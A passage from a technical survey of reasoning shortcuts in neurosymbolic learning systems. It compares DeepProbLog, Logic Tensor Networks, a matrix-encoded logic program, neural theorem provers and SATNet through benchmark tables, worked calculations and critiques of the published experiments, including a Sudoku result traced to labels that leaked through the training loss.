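The predictors differ most in collapse on Kand-Logic, where DeepProbLog left most concept values unused and Logic Tensor Networks used them all. But Logic Tensor Networks scored only 77 percent on the labels, and DeepProbLog's label score varied by 15 points between runs, so many of these models had not learned the task. The difference in collapse therefore does not show that fuzzy logic protects against merged concepts.

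DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned the labels about equally well only on SDD-OIA, where their concept scores differ by three points, which is within the variation between runs. Bortolotti and colleagues then switched both systems to the rules for an emergency ambulance. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 80 to 62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 82 to 72. The new scores varied between runs by 9 and 6 points respectively, so this is weak evidence that one system's concepts transfer better than the other's.

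Results on MNIST-EvenOdd also vary widely for a single architecture. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on labels in the 2023 experiments and 66 in rsbench. This 32-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between architectures. The choice of fuzzy operators may contribute, since it varies between implementations of Logic Tensor Networks.

### Which shortcuts training reaches

Unlike the concept scores, the collapse scores give information about frequency. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a network can get every training sum right while predicting only three digits. It reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 3, 5, 7, 3 and 5, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 3, 5, 3, 5 and 7. A second solution uses only 2, 4 and 6. Of the 36 label-preserving remappings, only these two use so few digits. Both misread every digit, which would explain concept scores close to zero.

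A network that uses three of the ten digits has a collapse of 70 percent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured a collapse of 68 percent for the Semantic Loss and 67 percent for DeepProbLog over ten runs, with label scores of 99 and 94. If all 36 remappings were equally likely, about one run in 18 would reach a three-digit solution. Both systems reached such a solution, or came close, in most runs. Training thus favours shortcuts that merge concepts under two quite different inference methods.

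In the same experiments, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 79 percent, meaning they used about two digits. Two digits are too few to get all the sums right, so these models had merged more digits than any shortcut allows, and their label score was only 66.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) also found that training reaches only some of the shortcuts that the rules permit. Xu trained models on rsbench's arithmetic tasks, ten times per task, and looked for cases in which a model gave the right answer from wrong digits. All 94 such cases were multiplications with the answer zero, where a wrong digit doesn't change the answer as long as another digit is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the cases moved from zero to 7.

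However, about two-thirds of these cases could be ordinary reading errors that happened not to matter, and training accounts for the rest. Xu calculated that independent misreadings of single digits, at each model's own error rates, would produce 6.2 such cases per run, while the models produced 9.4.

### Abductive Learning and the choice of optimiser

Abductive Learning might behave differently because it trains on concepts that the reasoner has corrected. Yang and colleagues showed theoretically that a suitable distance measure lowers its risk of shortcuts, but their result does not establish how often a trained system learns one.

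Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained such a system on MNIST-EvenOdd. Its concept score was 3 percent, about the same as for the other architectures. But it got only 70 percent of the sums right, and its label F1, which gives every possible answer equal weight, was 31 percent. This version therefore trained poorly, and its low concept score doesn't show how prone it is to shortcuts. After extra training on labelled digits, it reached 90 percent accuracy on the sums and a concept score of 93 percent.

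Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied how training leads to one solution over another. In their version of abductive learning, the reasoner weighs all the sets of concepts that fit the labels by the probability the network gives them, instead of picking one correction, and the network trains on the weighted average. They proved that each training step follows the gradient of the Semantic Loss, up to a constant factor, which makes two of the four main designs closely related in this respect.

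Their simplest example has four yes-or-no concepts in two pairs. The rules and labels allow three solutions: the correct one, one with the first pair reversed, and one with the second pair reversed. The network starts by leaning towards the wrong value for all four concepts, a combination the rules and labels don't allow. If the network learns both pairs at the same speed, both move to the correct values. If it learns the first pair more slowly, the second pair becomes correct while the first is still wrong. That combination is one of the allowed solutions, so the reasoner supports the first pair's wrong values and the network becomes confident in them.

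Gao and Jiang ran this example three times with the same labels, objective and starting point. They changed only the direction in which the network learned slowly, and each run ended in a different solution. They also proved that later changes to the optimiser cannot move the network to a different solution if every two solutions differ in at least two concepts, the network gives the allowed solutions a combined probability above one half, and the optimiser's steps stay small enough.

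The optimiser is the procedure that uses a network's errors to update its weights, and developers usually choose it for speed. In Gao and Jiang's experiments with images, two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, led to different solutions from the same supervision. How often a system learns a given shortcut can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the inference layer. A fair comparison of inference layers would have to use the same optimiser and settings for each, or try many settings for all of them.

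The same analysis includes a training failure that is not a shortcut. Training can settle in a state that mislabels concepts and violates some of the constraints, even when the correct concepts are the only solution a shared network can represent. Ambiguous knowledge does not cause this failure, which would be detectable from the model's errors on the labels.

### Changing the extractor instead of the reasoner

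Andolfi and Giunchiglia left the inference layers alone and replaced the part that recognises concepts. Their extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. For each concept, it averages the points of a few labelled images to get a prototype. It then classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²)

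Here f(x) is the point for image x and m_c is the prototype of concept c. Training on the sums still adjusts f, but the size of each adjustment now depends on how close f(x) is to each prototype. To classify an image of a 4 as a 7, the network has to move its point away from those of the labelled 4s, even though the images look similar.

For MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image of each digit and ran every system with ten random seeds. They also tested ordinary networks pretrained on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies. The table gives label accuracy and concept F1 as percentages. CCN+ is the fuzzy layer that enforces the rules.

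| System | Labels, ordinary | Concepts, ordinary | Concepts, pretrained | Labels, prototypes | Concepts, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 96 |
| Semantic Loss | 99 | 4 | 42 | 97 | 98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 61 | 5 | 39 | 91 | 95 |
| CCN+ | 92 | 1 | 22 | 96 | 95 |

With prototypes, all four systems recognised nearly all the digits, and label accuracy stayed high. The pretrained networks did much worse despite being trained on the same labelled digits, so the labels alone don't account for the gain. Using the labels more intensively narrowed the gap in some cases. A Semantic Loss network that was trained on the labelled images again before every pass through the data reached a concept score of 94.

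The four systems derive their labels through different inference layers, but their scores in the last column all fall between 95 and 98. This strongly supports the view that the extractor and the training signal matter more than the reasoner, at least on this task.

Prototypes need labelled examples to remove the ambiguity. In counting the remaining shortcuts, Andolfi and Giunchiglia assume that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and that labelled examples match the prototypes to the right concepts. On Kand-Logic, leaving two concepts without any labelled example lowered DeepProbLog's concept score from 94 to 42.

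In their other results on Kand-Logic, the ordinary systems scored between 20 and 25 percent on concepts, but they got only half of the yes-or-no labels right, no better than chance. They had not learned the task, so their low concept scores were not caused by shortcuts. With prototypes, DeepProbLog got 99 percent of the labels right. Most of the improvement in its concept score came from the labelled examples, since a pretrained ordinary network scored 91 percent on concepts, compared with 94 percent with prototypes.

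Prototypes helped much less on the real driving scenes, where Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames and tested only DeepProbLog. The concept score rose from 8 to 16 percent, but the prototype model still misidentified most concepts. Collapse fell from 82 to 35 percent, meaning that the model used more of its concepts, but label accuracy also fell, from 77 to 63 percent. They attribute the lower accuracy to the unbalanced data, in which a network can score well by reporting most concepts as absent.

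### How few reasoners the experiments cover

Most of the evidence on how often reasoning shortcuts occur comes from testing DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on small tasks with handwritten digits. CCN+ and Abductive Learning appear in a single comparison, on MNIST-EvenOdd. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* adds DeepStochLog and NeurASP, another probabilistic system. None of these experiments includes NeuPSL or Scallop.

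The number of runs also limits the conclusions. If all ten runs of a system end in a shortcut, the true rate could be as low as 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 30 runs out of 30, it could be as low as 90 percent. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that shortcuts are common in an architecture, but not that two architectures learn them equally often.

The experiments establish that shortcuts are common under both probabilistic and fuzzy reasoning when the extractor and the labels allow them. They do not establish the strongest version of equal exposure, that training ends in shortcuts at the same rate in all systems. The results on the product task count against a related idea, that systems with the same shortcuts and equally good labels will end up with equally good concepts.

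## Differentiable logic programming and symbols stored as vectors

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Akihiro Takemura and Katsumi Inoue argue that the inference layer affects shortcuts, although no inference layer should be able to remove them on its own if they come from the knowledge. They write the rules as matrices and report that connecting them to a network this way greatly reduces shortcuts. Neural theorem provers depart further from ordinary logic, because they store symbols as vectors and let similar symbols stand in for each other.

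### A logic program as matrices

Many neurosymbolic systems call a symbolic solver at every training step, which can take most of the training time. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, replaced the solver with a few matrix multiplications. One matrix, Q, has a row for each rule and a column for each statement and each negated statement. A 1 marks a condition of the rule. For the driving task, without the columns that contain only zeros, Q looks like this:

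| Rule | Red light | Pedestrian | No red light | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if there is a red light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop if there is a pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go if there is neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A second matrix, D, links each rule to its conclusion. Here it links the first two rules to "stop" and the third to "go".

The network gives each statement a degree of truth. The vector w lists these degrees, followed by those of the negated statements. The system then calculates the degree of every conclusion:

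h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w))))

Suppose "red light" has degree 0.5 and "pedestrian" has 0.2. For each rule, the product Q(1 − w) adds up how far the conditions fall short of being true, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting these from 1 gives the three rules degrees of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. D adds the first two, so "stop" has degree 0.7 and "go" has 0.3. The min operations cap each total at 1, so this is the bounded sum used in Łukasiewicz logic.

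When every degree is 0 or 1, the matrices agree with ordinary logic. Takemura and Inoue proved that h then reproduces the truth values of the statements exactly when those values satisfy the program and every true statement has a rule that makes it true. Deterministic shortcuts therefore exist in this system, as they do in the others.

The uncertain shortcuts of Łukasiewicz logic also exist here, including the half-and-half answer to a lone pedestrian. This contradicts the 2026 argument's claim that the encoding forces each statement to take a "near-binary value". Takemura and Inoue had already listed this limitation in 2024: their semantics is valid only for values of exactly 0 or 1.

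### Digit addition gives the same loss as DeepProbLog

Rules can also be prohibitions. For digit addition, the 2024 encoding forbids the label 1 unless the digits are 0 and 1, in either order, and it restricts every other sum similarly. In the 2026 version, breaking a prohibition makes an extra statement, z, true. Training keeps z false, and all the rules fit into one matrix.

The statements in these rules describe pairs of digits, such as "the first image shows a 0 and the second a 1". The network outputs ten probabilities for each image, and the system multiplies one from each image to get a degree for each pair. In the DeepProbLog example of a 0 followed by a 1, the two pairs that add up to 1 get degrees of 0.48 and 0.02. The prohibition for the sum 1 is therefore violated to degree 1 − (0.48 + 0.02) = 0.5, and the loss is −log(1 − 0.5) = −log 0.5.

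DeepProbLog gives the label 1 a probability of 0.50 in this example, so its usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is also −log 0.5. The two losses agree for every sum. Two images can't show two different pairs at once, so the degrees of the pairs never add up to more than 1, the cap has no effect, and the bounded sum equals the probability of the label. This follows from the published formulas, though Takemura and Inoue do not point it out. If the prohibitions list every pair that fits each sum, the matrix system and DeepProbLog have the same loss, up to a constant factor, and therefore the same shortcuts on this task, including the uncertain ones.

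The 2024 results fit this calculation. Networks trained on single-digit sums classified 97.5 percent of digits correctly with the matrix prohibitions and 97.8 percent with DeepProbLog. The main difference was training time, which was 31 seconds with the matrix prohibitions and 471 seconds with DeepProbLog. On a task about membership in a set of five digits, the matrix system finished in about 12 seconds, while DeepProbLog and two other solver-based systems exceeded the 30-minute limit.

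Takemura and Inoue also compared fuzzy operators on digit addition in 2026. Digit accuracy was 91.7 percent with the product operators, 88.5 percent with the matrix encoding and 82.9 percent with the Gödel operators. But the matrix encoding scored 95.4 percent on the same task in another experiment in the paper, so gaps of this size may reflect the training settings as much as the logic.

### Learning a digit without labels

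The 2026 paper tests the matrix system on two kinds of failure. The first is vacuous satisfaction, tested with the missing-digit task of Li and colleagues, in which the 6s are unlabelled and a rule about upside-down 9s has to make up for the missing labels. Takemura and Inoue also ran the reverse task, with the 9s unlabelled. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

| System | Accuracy on all digits | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 | Reverse task: 9 read as 9 |
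|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Matrix system | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 65.6 |

The matrix system and DeepStochLog learned the unlabelled digit, and the others almost never did. The bounded sum may explain the matrix system's success. Let r be the degree to which the rotated image is a 9 and s the degree to which the original is a 6. The system breaks the rule to the degree r − s, or 0 if s is larger. Lowering r and raising s by the same amount therefore reduce the violation equally.

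Under the product operators, lowering r is an easier way to satisfy the rule than raising s, as the earlier calculation for this task showed, and the gap widens as r falls. When r is 0.1 and s is 0.01, the rule's degree changes at a rate of 0.99 with r but only 0.1 with s. As the network stops recognizing 9s, the gradient for learning the 6 therefore shrinks. With the bounded sum, the two rates stay equal until s catches up with r. No experiment isolates this effect, and even with equal rates, one of the two changes may be easier for a network to make.

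There is also a more general reason to doubt that the matrices deserve the credit. Takemura and Inoue emphasise that each entry of their matrix stands for one definite statement, a property they call explicit grounding. NeurASP has this property too, but it never recognised a 6. DeepStochLog, which calculates probabilities as DeepProbLog does, did better than the matrix system. But its task was written as a grammar that turns a rotated 9 into a 6, so the two probabilistic systems did not work from the same formula. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that explicit grounding isn't enough on its own and suggest that the optimisation method also matters.

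Another reason for caution is that the method of Li and colleagues recognised none of the unlabelled 6s in the 2026 comparison, although it recognised 97.7 percent in their own experiment. The comparison gave every system 10,000 training examples, five passes through the data and the same learning rate, so it also measures how well each system works with those settings.

The systems' learned ability to recognise 6s transferred only partly to USPS, the older handwriting dataset. The matrix system recognised 42.4 percent of the 6s there and DeepStochLog 56.6 percent.

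### The three readings of MNIST-Half

The second test concerns reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MNIST-Half as a task with a few known shortcuts. It uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A single network reads both images.

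The first sum forces the network to read a 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read a 1 as 1. If it reads a 2 as some digit x, it must read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. All three values have to lie between 0 and 4, so x can be 2, 3 or 4. The intended reading is x = 2. The other two values give the shortcuts described earlier, in which the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2.

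A network with outputs for all ten digits has three more shortcuts, because x can also be 0, 1 or 5. In both versions, every shortcut classifies 0 and 1 correctly and misclassifies every 2, 3 and 4.

This makes shortcuts easy to recognise from the scores. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half five times each. All three got 98 or 99 percent of the sums right and 42 or 43 percent of the digits. If the training pairs appear in both orders equally often, 6 of every 14 digits are a 0 or a 1, so a network that has learned a shortcut should read 42.9 percent of them correctly.

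The scores on new combinations of the same digits also match what the shortcuts would produce. Of the 18 ordered pairs missing from the training data, both shortcuts get the sum right only for 1 + 1, an accuracy of 5.6 percent. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored 6 percent. The Semantic Loss scored 1 percent, and it can fall below 5.6 percent because its network predicts the sum without applying the addition rule. All three systems therefore almost certainly learned complete shortcuts.

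### Adding sums to remove the ambiguity

Takemura and Inoue trained their system and several others on five versions of MNIST-Half. Case 1 is the original task, and Case 2 adds the sum 0 + 2 = 2. Case 3 adds 0 + 3 = 3 to Case 2, Case 4 instead adds 0 + 4 = 4, and Case 5 includes all three new sums. They expected each new sum to rule out more wrong readings. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly, averaged over ten runs.

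| System | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 21.1 | 26.2 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
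| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix system | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

In Case 2, adding the constraint 0 + 2 = 2 fixes x at 2, and the sums 5 and 6 then determine the 3 and the 4. Only the intended reading remains, so no failure in Cases 2 to 5 can be a reasoning shortcut. Any network that consistently misreads a digit in those cases must also get some training sums wrong. The count of possible readings therefore does not support Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that systems with explicit grounding can use new constraints to correct their concepts, while systems without it struggle to escape their initial shortcuts.

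Shortcuts do exist in Case 1, and the score to expect from one depends on how many images of each digit are in the test set. The standard MNIST test set has 980 images of 0, 1,135 of 1, 1,032 of 2, 1,010 of 3 and 982 of 4, or 5,139 in total. A network that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly scores 2,115 out of 5,139, or 41.2 percent. A network that reads every image as a 0 scores 980, or 19.1 percent. These percentages are calculated from the image counts and are not results that Takemura and Inoue report.

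The matrix system scored 41.1 percent in Case 1, almost exactly what a shortcut would give. If even one of the ten runs had learned the correct digits and the other nine a shortcut, the average would have been about 47 percent. The paper doesn't report how many sums the networks got right on this task, so we can't be sure from the score that they had learned shortcuts, but we see no sign in it that the matrices prevented any.

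Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1 percent in all five cases, and the Semantic Loss had the same score in the first two. A network that called every image a 0 would also score 19.1 percent. It would get every sum wrong except 0 + 0, so it would not have learned a shortcut, even in Case 1. DeepProbLog scored 0.2 percent, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing at random among ten digits. A shortcut would read the 0s and 1s correctly, whereas a score near zero requires the network to misread nearly everything, including the 0s that the first sum determines. Failed training could cause this, and so could a mismatch between outputs and digits in the scoring.

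The same three systems learned the sums of Case 1 almost perfectly in the 2024 experiments, so the training settings are a likely cause. Marconato and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each system and added an entropy term to Logic Tensor Networks because training them was unstable. Takemura and Inoue used one learning rate and five passes through the data for every system. The calculation for digit addition also suggests that the settings matter, because DeepProbLog and the matrix system should have the same loss when both allow all the pairs that fit a sum.

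The matrix system's rise from 68.3 to 99.5 percent is a real improvement, but the shortcuts have already disappeared by Case 2. The later sums pair the 3 and the 4 with a 0, which is easy to learn, so the network no longer has to work out those digits from the sums 5 and 6. Case 3 has no sum that pairs the 4 with a 0, and Case 4 has none that pairs the 3 with a 0. In both cases, the network's scores are close to the 80 or 81 percent of a network that reads four of the five digits correctly. But an average over ten runs could hide other patterns.

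NeurASP shows how much the form of the rules can affect training. In Case 2, it scored 97.4 percent when the program listed the possible pairs and 41.1 percent when the program used an arithmetic rule, even though both programs allow only the correct reading.

### The printed rule for the sum 5

The matrix rules as printed in the 2026 paper would change the knowledge. The prohibition for the sum 5 lists only the pair (2, 3), and the one for the sum 6 lists only (2, 4). A network that reads a 2 and a 3 as 3 and 2 would then break the rule, although 3 + 2 is also 5. So the printed rules would rule out both shortcuts in Case 1 before Takemura and Inoue add any sums.

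Such a rule is stronger than addition because a label of 5 identifies the two digits, much as direct concept labels would. If the matrix system had used this rule while DeepProbLog used ordinary addition, the comparison would not show whether matrices reduce shortcuts.

The experiments probably used a fuller version of the printed rules. Takemura and Inoue describe those rules as illustrations, state that Case 1 allows three readings, and say that all systems had the same information. Their 2024 encoding lists every pair that fits a sum, and the program they give for NeurASP includes (3, 2) and (4, 1) for the sum 5. The score of 41.1 percent also suggests a fuller list, because a shortcut would produce that score and the printed rules allow no shortcuts. Only the actual matrices could confirm this.

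### Addition modulo k

The appendix to the 2026 paper contains another ambiguous task, in which the network sees two digits and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by k. For k = 7, replacing a 0 with a 7, a 1 with an 8, or a 2 with a 9 never changes the label, so a network can treat the digits in each pair as identical and still get every label right.

If a network gives all the digits with the same remainder the label of one of them, it classifies k of the ten digits correctly, so its accuracy should be about 10k percent. The table compares this estimate with the results for 25,600 training examples.

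| k | Expected if digits merge | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Matrix system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 |
| 7 | 70 | 71.3 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 54.0 |
| 8 | 80 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 61.6 |
| 9 | 90 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 63.5 |

DeepProbLog is within about four points of the expected value in every row, which suggests that it learned the remainders and merged the digits that the labels can't separate. The matrix system reads fewer digits correctly than the other three in all six rows. Its lower scores could result from failed training or from shortcuts that swap digits instead of merging them, but they do not fit the claim that its design protects concepts. For k = 2, 5 and 10, every system scored below 18 percent, so most of those networks probably hadn't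 learned the task.

### Neural theorem provers

The matrix system gives symbols such as "red light" and "pedestrian" their own columns, but a neural theorem prover does not keep its symbols separate. Rocktäschel and Riedel designed the prover in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) to complete knowledge bases, which are collections of facts such as "Abe is the father of Homer".

The prover works backwards from a question, as the programming language Prolog does. To prove that Abe is Bart's grandfather, it looks for a rule with a matching conclusion, such as "X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is a parent of Y". It replaces X with Abe and Y with Bart, then tries to prove the two conditions from the known facts. Logicians call the matching step unification. In Prolog, a match fails if two names differ, so a rule about "grandfather of" can't be used to answer a question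 about "grandpa of".

Rocktäschel and Riedel replaced this strict test with soft unification. Each relation and each individual has a vector, a list of numbers that training can change. With the settings in their experiments, the match between two symbols a and b has the score

exp(−‖θ_a − θ_b‖)

where θ_a and θ_b are the two vectors. Identical symbols score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. A proof is only as good as its weakest match, and the prover answers with the score of its best proof. If "grandpa of" and "grandfather of" have similar vectors, a rule written for one also works for the other.

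Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers those of randomly chosen statements not in the knowledge base. Similar symbols should therefore end up close together. Rocktäschel and Riedel report that their prover outperformed ComplEx, a leading neural method at the time, on three of four knowledge bases.

### How two symbols merge

A small version of the driving task shows how soft unification can go wrong. Suppose the only rule is "stop if there is a red light". The known facts are that scene 1 has a red light and scene 2 has a pedestrian, and both scenes are labelled "stop" in the training data.

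For scene 2, the prover has to show there is a red light. It can match "red light" with "pedestrian" and use the fact about the pedestrian. If the two vectors are 0.9 apart, this proof scores exp(−0.9), or about 0.41. Training pulls the vectors together to raise the score, which reaches 0.90 at a distance of 0.1. The prover then gives the right answer for scene 2, but it also scores the false statement that scene 2 has a red light at 0.90.

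Another proof would match scene 2 with scene 1 and use the red light there. If the two scene vectors are 1.2 apart, this proof scores only 0.30. According to *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019), each training step changes only the two vectors in the weakest match of the best proof. Training would therefore merge "red light" with "pedestrian" and leave the scene vectors unchanged. If the starting distances were reversed, it would merge the scenes instead, so the random starting vectors can determine which distinction the prover loses.

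*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which a prover can use the fact that An is Bob's mother to conclude that Bob is An's child. One proof matches "mother" with "child" and An with Bob. The conclusion is true, but the proof treats two different people as interchangeable.

Adding the missing rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian", removes the pressure to merge the two driving concepts, because the prover can now prove "stop" for scene 2 with a score of 1 without merging them. But merging them still wouldn't hurt performance on questions about stopping, since both concepts lead to the same answer. The same ambiguity produces the shortcut in an ordinary predictor. The randomly chosen false statements could help. If one of them is "scene 2 has a red light", training lowers its score and pushes the two vectors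 apart.

### What the general argument still covers

Soft unification can violate the second premise of the general argument, that every inference layer returns the label implied by K when the concepts are definite. In the version with one rule, the facts are definite and nothing in K implies stopping for a pedestrian, yet the prover returns "stop" with a score of 0.90. The error comes from how the prover applies K, so it would not be detected by counting concept remappings.

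The premise holds in the limiting case where different symbols never match. *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2020) includes neural theorem provers among the systems that behave like the logical systems they are based on in limiting cases and differ from them in between. A trained prover can approach this limit but not reach it, because vectors at a finite distance always have a matching score above zero.

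Deterministic shortcuts should largely remain possible. Suppose an image classifier supplied the facts and always reported a red light in place of a pedestrian. The prover would find an exact match for the rule about red lights and answer "stop" with a score of 1. However, wrong answers could also get scores above zero through loose matches, and these scores may differ between the correct concepts and the shortcut. The two would then have different training losses, whereas the general argument requires them to be equal.

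Rocktäschel and Riedel's prover can also learn rules. A developer supplies a template such as "r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)", and training finds vectors for the unknown relations r, s and t. K is then no longer fixed, which makes joint reasoning shortcuts possible, where the rules can be wrong as well as the concepts.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues cites no measurement of shortcuts in neural theorem provers, either in the original or in a 2023 version by Maene and De Raedt that gives soft matches a probabilistic meaning. Accuracy on missing facts doesn't show whether a prover has learned a shortcut, since it can predict those facts correctly even after merging symbols. A direct test would train a prover on questions that treat two relations alike and then ask about each relation separately, as with the red light in scene 2.

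## SATNet: learned rules and the failure to ground symbols

Neural theorem provers can learn rules only by filling in templates that a developer supplies, whereas SATNet starts with no rules. Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) introduced it as a network layer that learns from examples which statements can be true together, and reported that it could learn Sudoku from pictures of puzzles. A survey by Marconato and colleagues lists SATNet among the systems in which researchers have already identified shortcuts, but the published experiments show a different failure, in which SATNet doesn't learn the task at all.

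### A solver that learns its clauses

A clause is a set of statements joined by "or", such as "red light or pedestrian". The maximum satisfiability problem (MAXSAT) is to find the truth values that make as many clauses true as possible. Ordinary solvers switch statements between true and false, which provides no gradient for gradient descent to follow. SATNet instead represents each statement by a vector of length 1, which can turn gradually.

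One fixed vector, v⊤, stands for "true". A statement is true if its vector points the same way as v⊤ and false if it points the opposite way. At right angles to v⊤, the statement has a probability of one half. The layer holds the vectors of the known statements fixed and turns the others to minimise

Σⱼ ‖ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ vᵢ ‖²

Here j runs over the clauses and i over the statements, including v⊤, and sᵢⱼ is the coefficient of statement i in clause j. For "red light or pedestrian", the inner sum is v_red + v_ped − v⊤, apart from a scaling factor. This sum has length 1 if at least one of the statements is true. If both are false, it has length 3, and its square is 9. If the input sets "red light" to false, the layer will therefore turn the "pedestrian" vector towards "true". When the search ends, the layer converts the angle between each vector and v⊤ back into a probability.

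A person writes the clauses for an ordinary solver, but SATNet learns them by adjusting the numbers sᵢⱼ as weights during training. Wang and colleagues derived how the solution changes with these weights and with the inputs, so training can use an error in the answer to correct both the clauses and a neural network that feeds the layer. The developer chooses only the number of clauses and the number of auxiliary variables, which are extra statements with no assigned meaning that help express complicated rules in few clauses. Since the weights can take any real value, a learned clause need not match any rule a person would write. Theorem provers also store symbols as vectors, but they learn those vectors, whereas SATNet computes them for each input and learns the clauses.

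For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues used 729 statements such as "this cell holds a 7", one for each cell and digit, with 300 auxiliary variables and 600 clauses. After training on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, SATNet solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 new puzzles. A convolutional network solved 15.1 percent, even with a map of the empty cells. Shuffling the 729 statements the same way for every puzzle left SATNet's accuracy at 98.3 percent, so it hadn't relied on the layout of the grid.

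Wang and colleagues then replaced the printed digits with MNIST images, using a 0 for each empty cell. A convolutional network read every cell and passed its probabilities to the SATNet layer, and the two trained together. This system solved 63.2 percent of the test boards. They compared this with an estimated ceiling of 74.7 percent, the chance that a digit reader with 99.2 percent accuracy gets all 36.2 clues of an average board right.

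### Labels that leaked through the loss

The result suggested that SATNet had learned the digits and the rules together from solved boards. Chang, Flokas and colleagues traced the result to labels that the training code supplied by accident (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, 2023, first presented in 2020).

The training loss compared the completed board with the solution in all 81 cells, including the clues. It therefore had two parts:

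loss = Σ (error in the clue cells) + Σ (error in the empty cells)

With printed digits, the first part of the loss is always zero because the layer copies the clues to its output unchanged. But with images, the layer copies the digit reader's guesses. If the reader misreads a 3 as an 8, the loss compares that 8 with the 3 in the solution and corrects the reader directly. Across 9,000 boards, these comparisons amount to about 326,000 labels for individual clue images.

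Masking the clue cells removes the first part of the loss. Chang and colleagues ran the original code with and without the mask, ten times each.

| Puzzle | Loss | Training boards solved | Test boards solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed digits | All cells | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Printed digits | Empty cells only | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Images | All cells | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Images | Empty cells only | 0% | 0% |

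The mask made no difference when puzzles were given as symbols, so SATNet really can learn the rules of Sudoku from them. When puzzles were given as images, the masked system solved none, and its digit classifier never did better than chance.

Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs on images failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the digit reader first learned to classify digits while the number of solved boards stayed at zero, and the SATNet layer began to learn Sudoku only after that. Chang and colleagues took the eight failures as further evidence that SATNet has difficulty grounding symbols.

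Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a more ordinary cause for the high failure rate with leaked labels in the software. The code contained a small error in the gradient calculation, and it took the predictions for the clue cells from the SATNet layer's output instead of directly from the digit reader. The two sets of predictions have the same values but produce different corrections to the reader. With both problems fixed, SATNet trained reliably on the leaked labels and solved 66.5 percent of boards on average. Without the clue labels, the corrected version still solved none, so the software problems do not explain that failure. It read 11.6 percent of the clues correctly, about what guessing among nine digits would give.

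### The MNIST mapping problem

Misreading any one clue on a Sudoku board can spoil the solution, so Chang and colleagues designed a much easier test. The system receives one MNIST image and must switch on the output variable for its digit. A convolutional network has to sort the images into ten unlabeled input variables, and the SATNet layer has to learn which input variable goes with which output.

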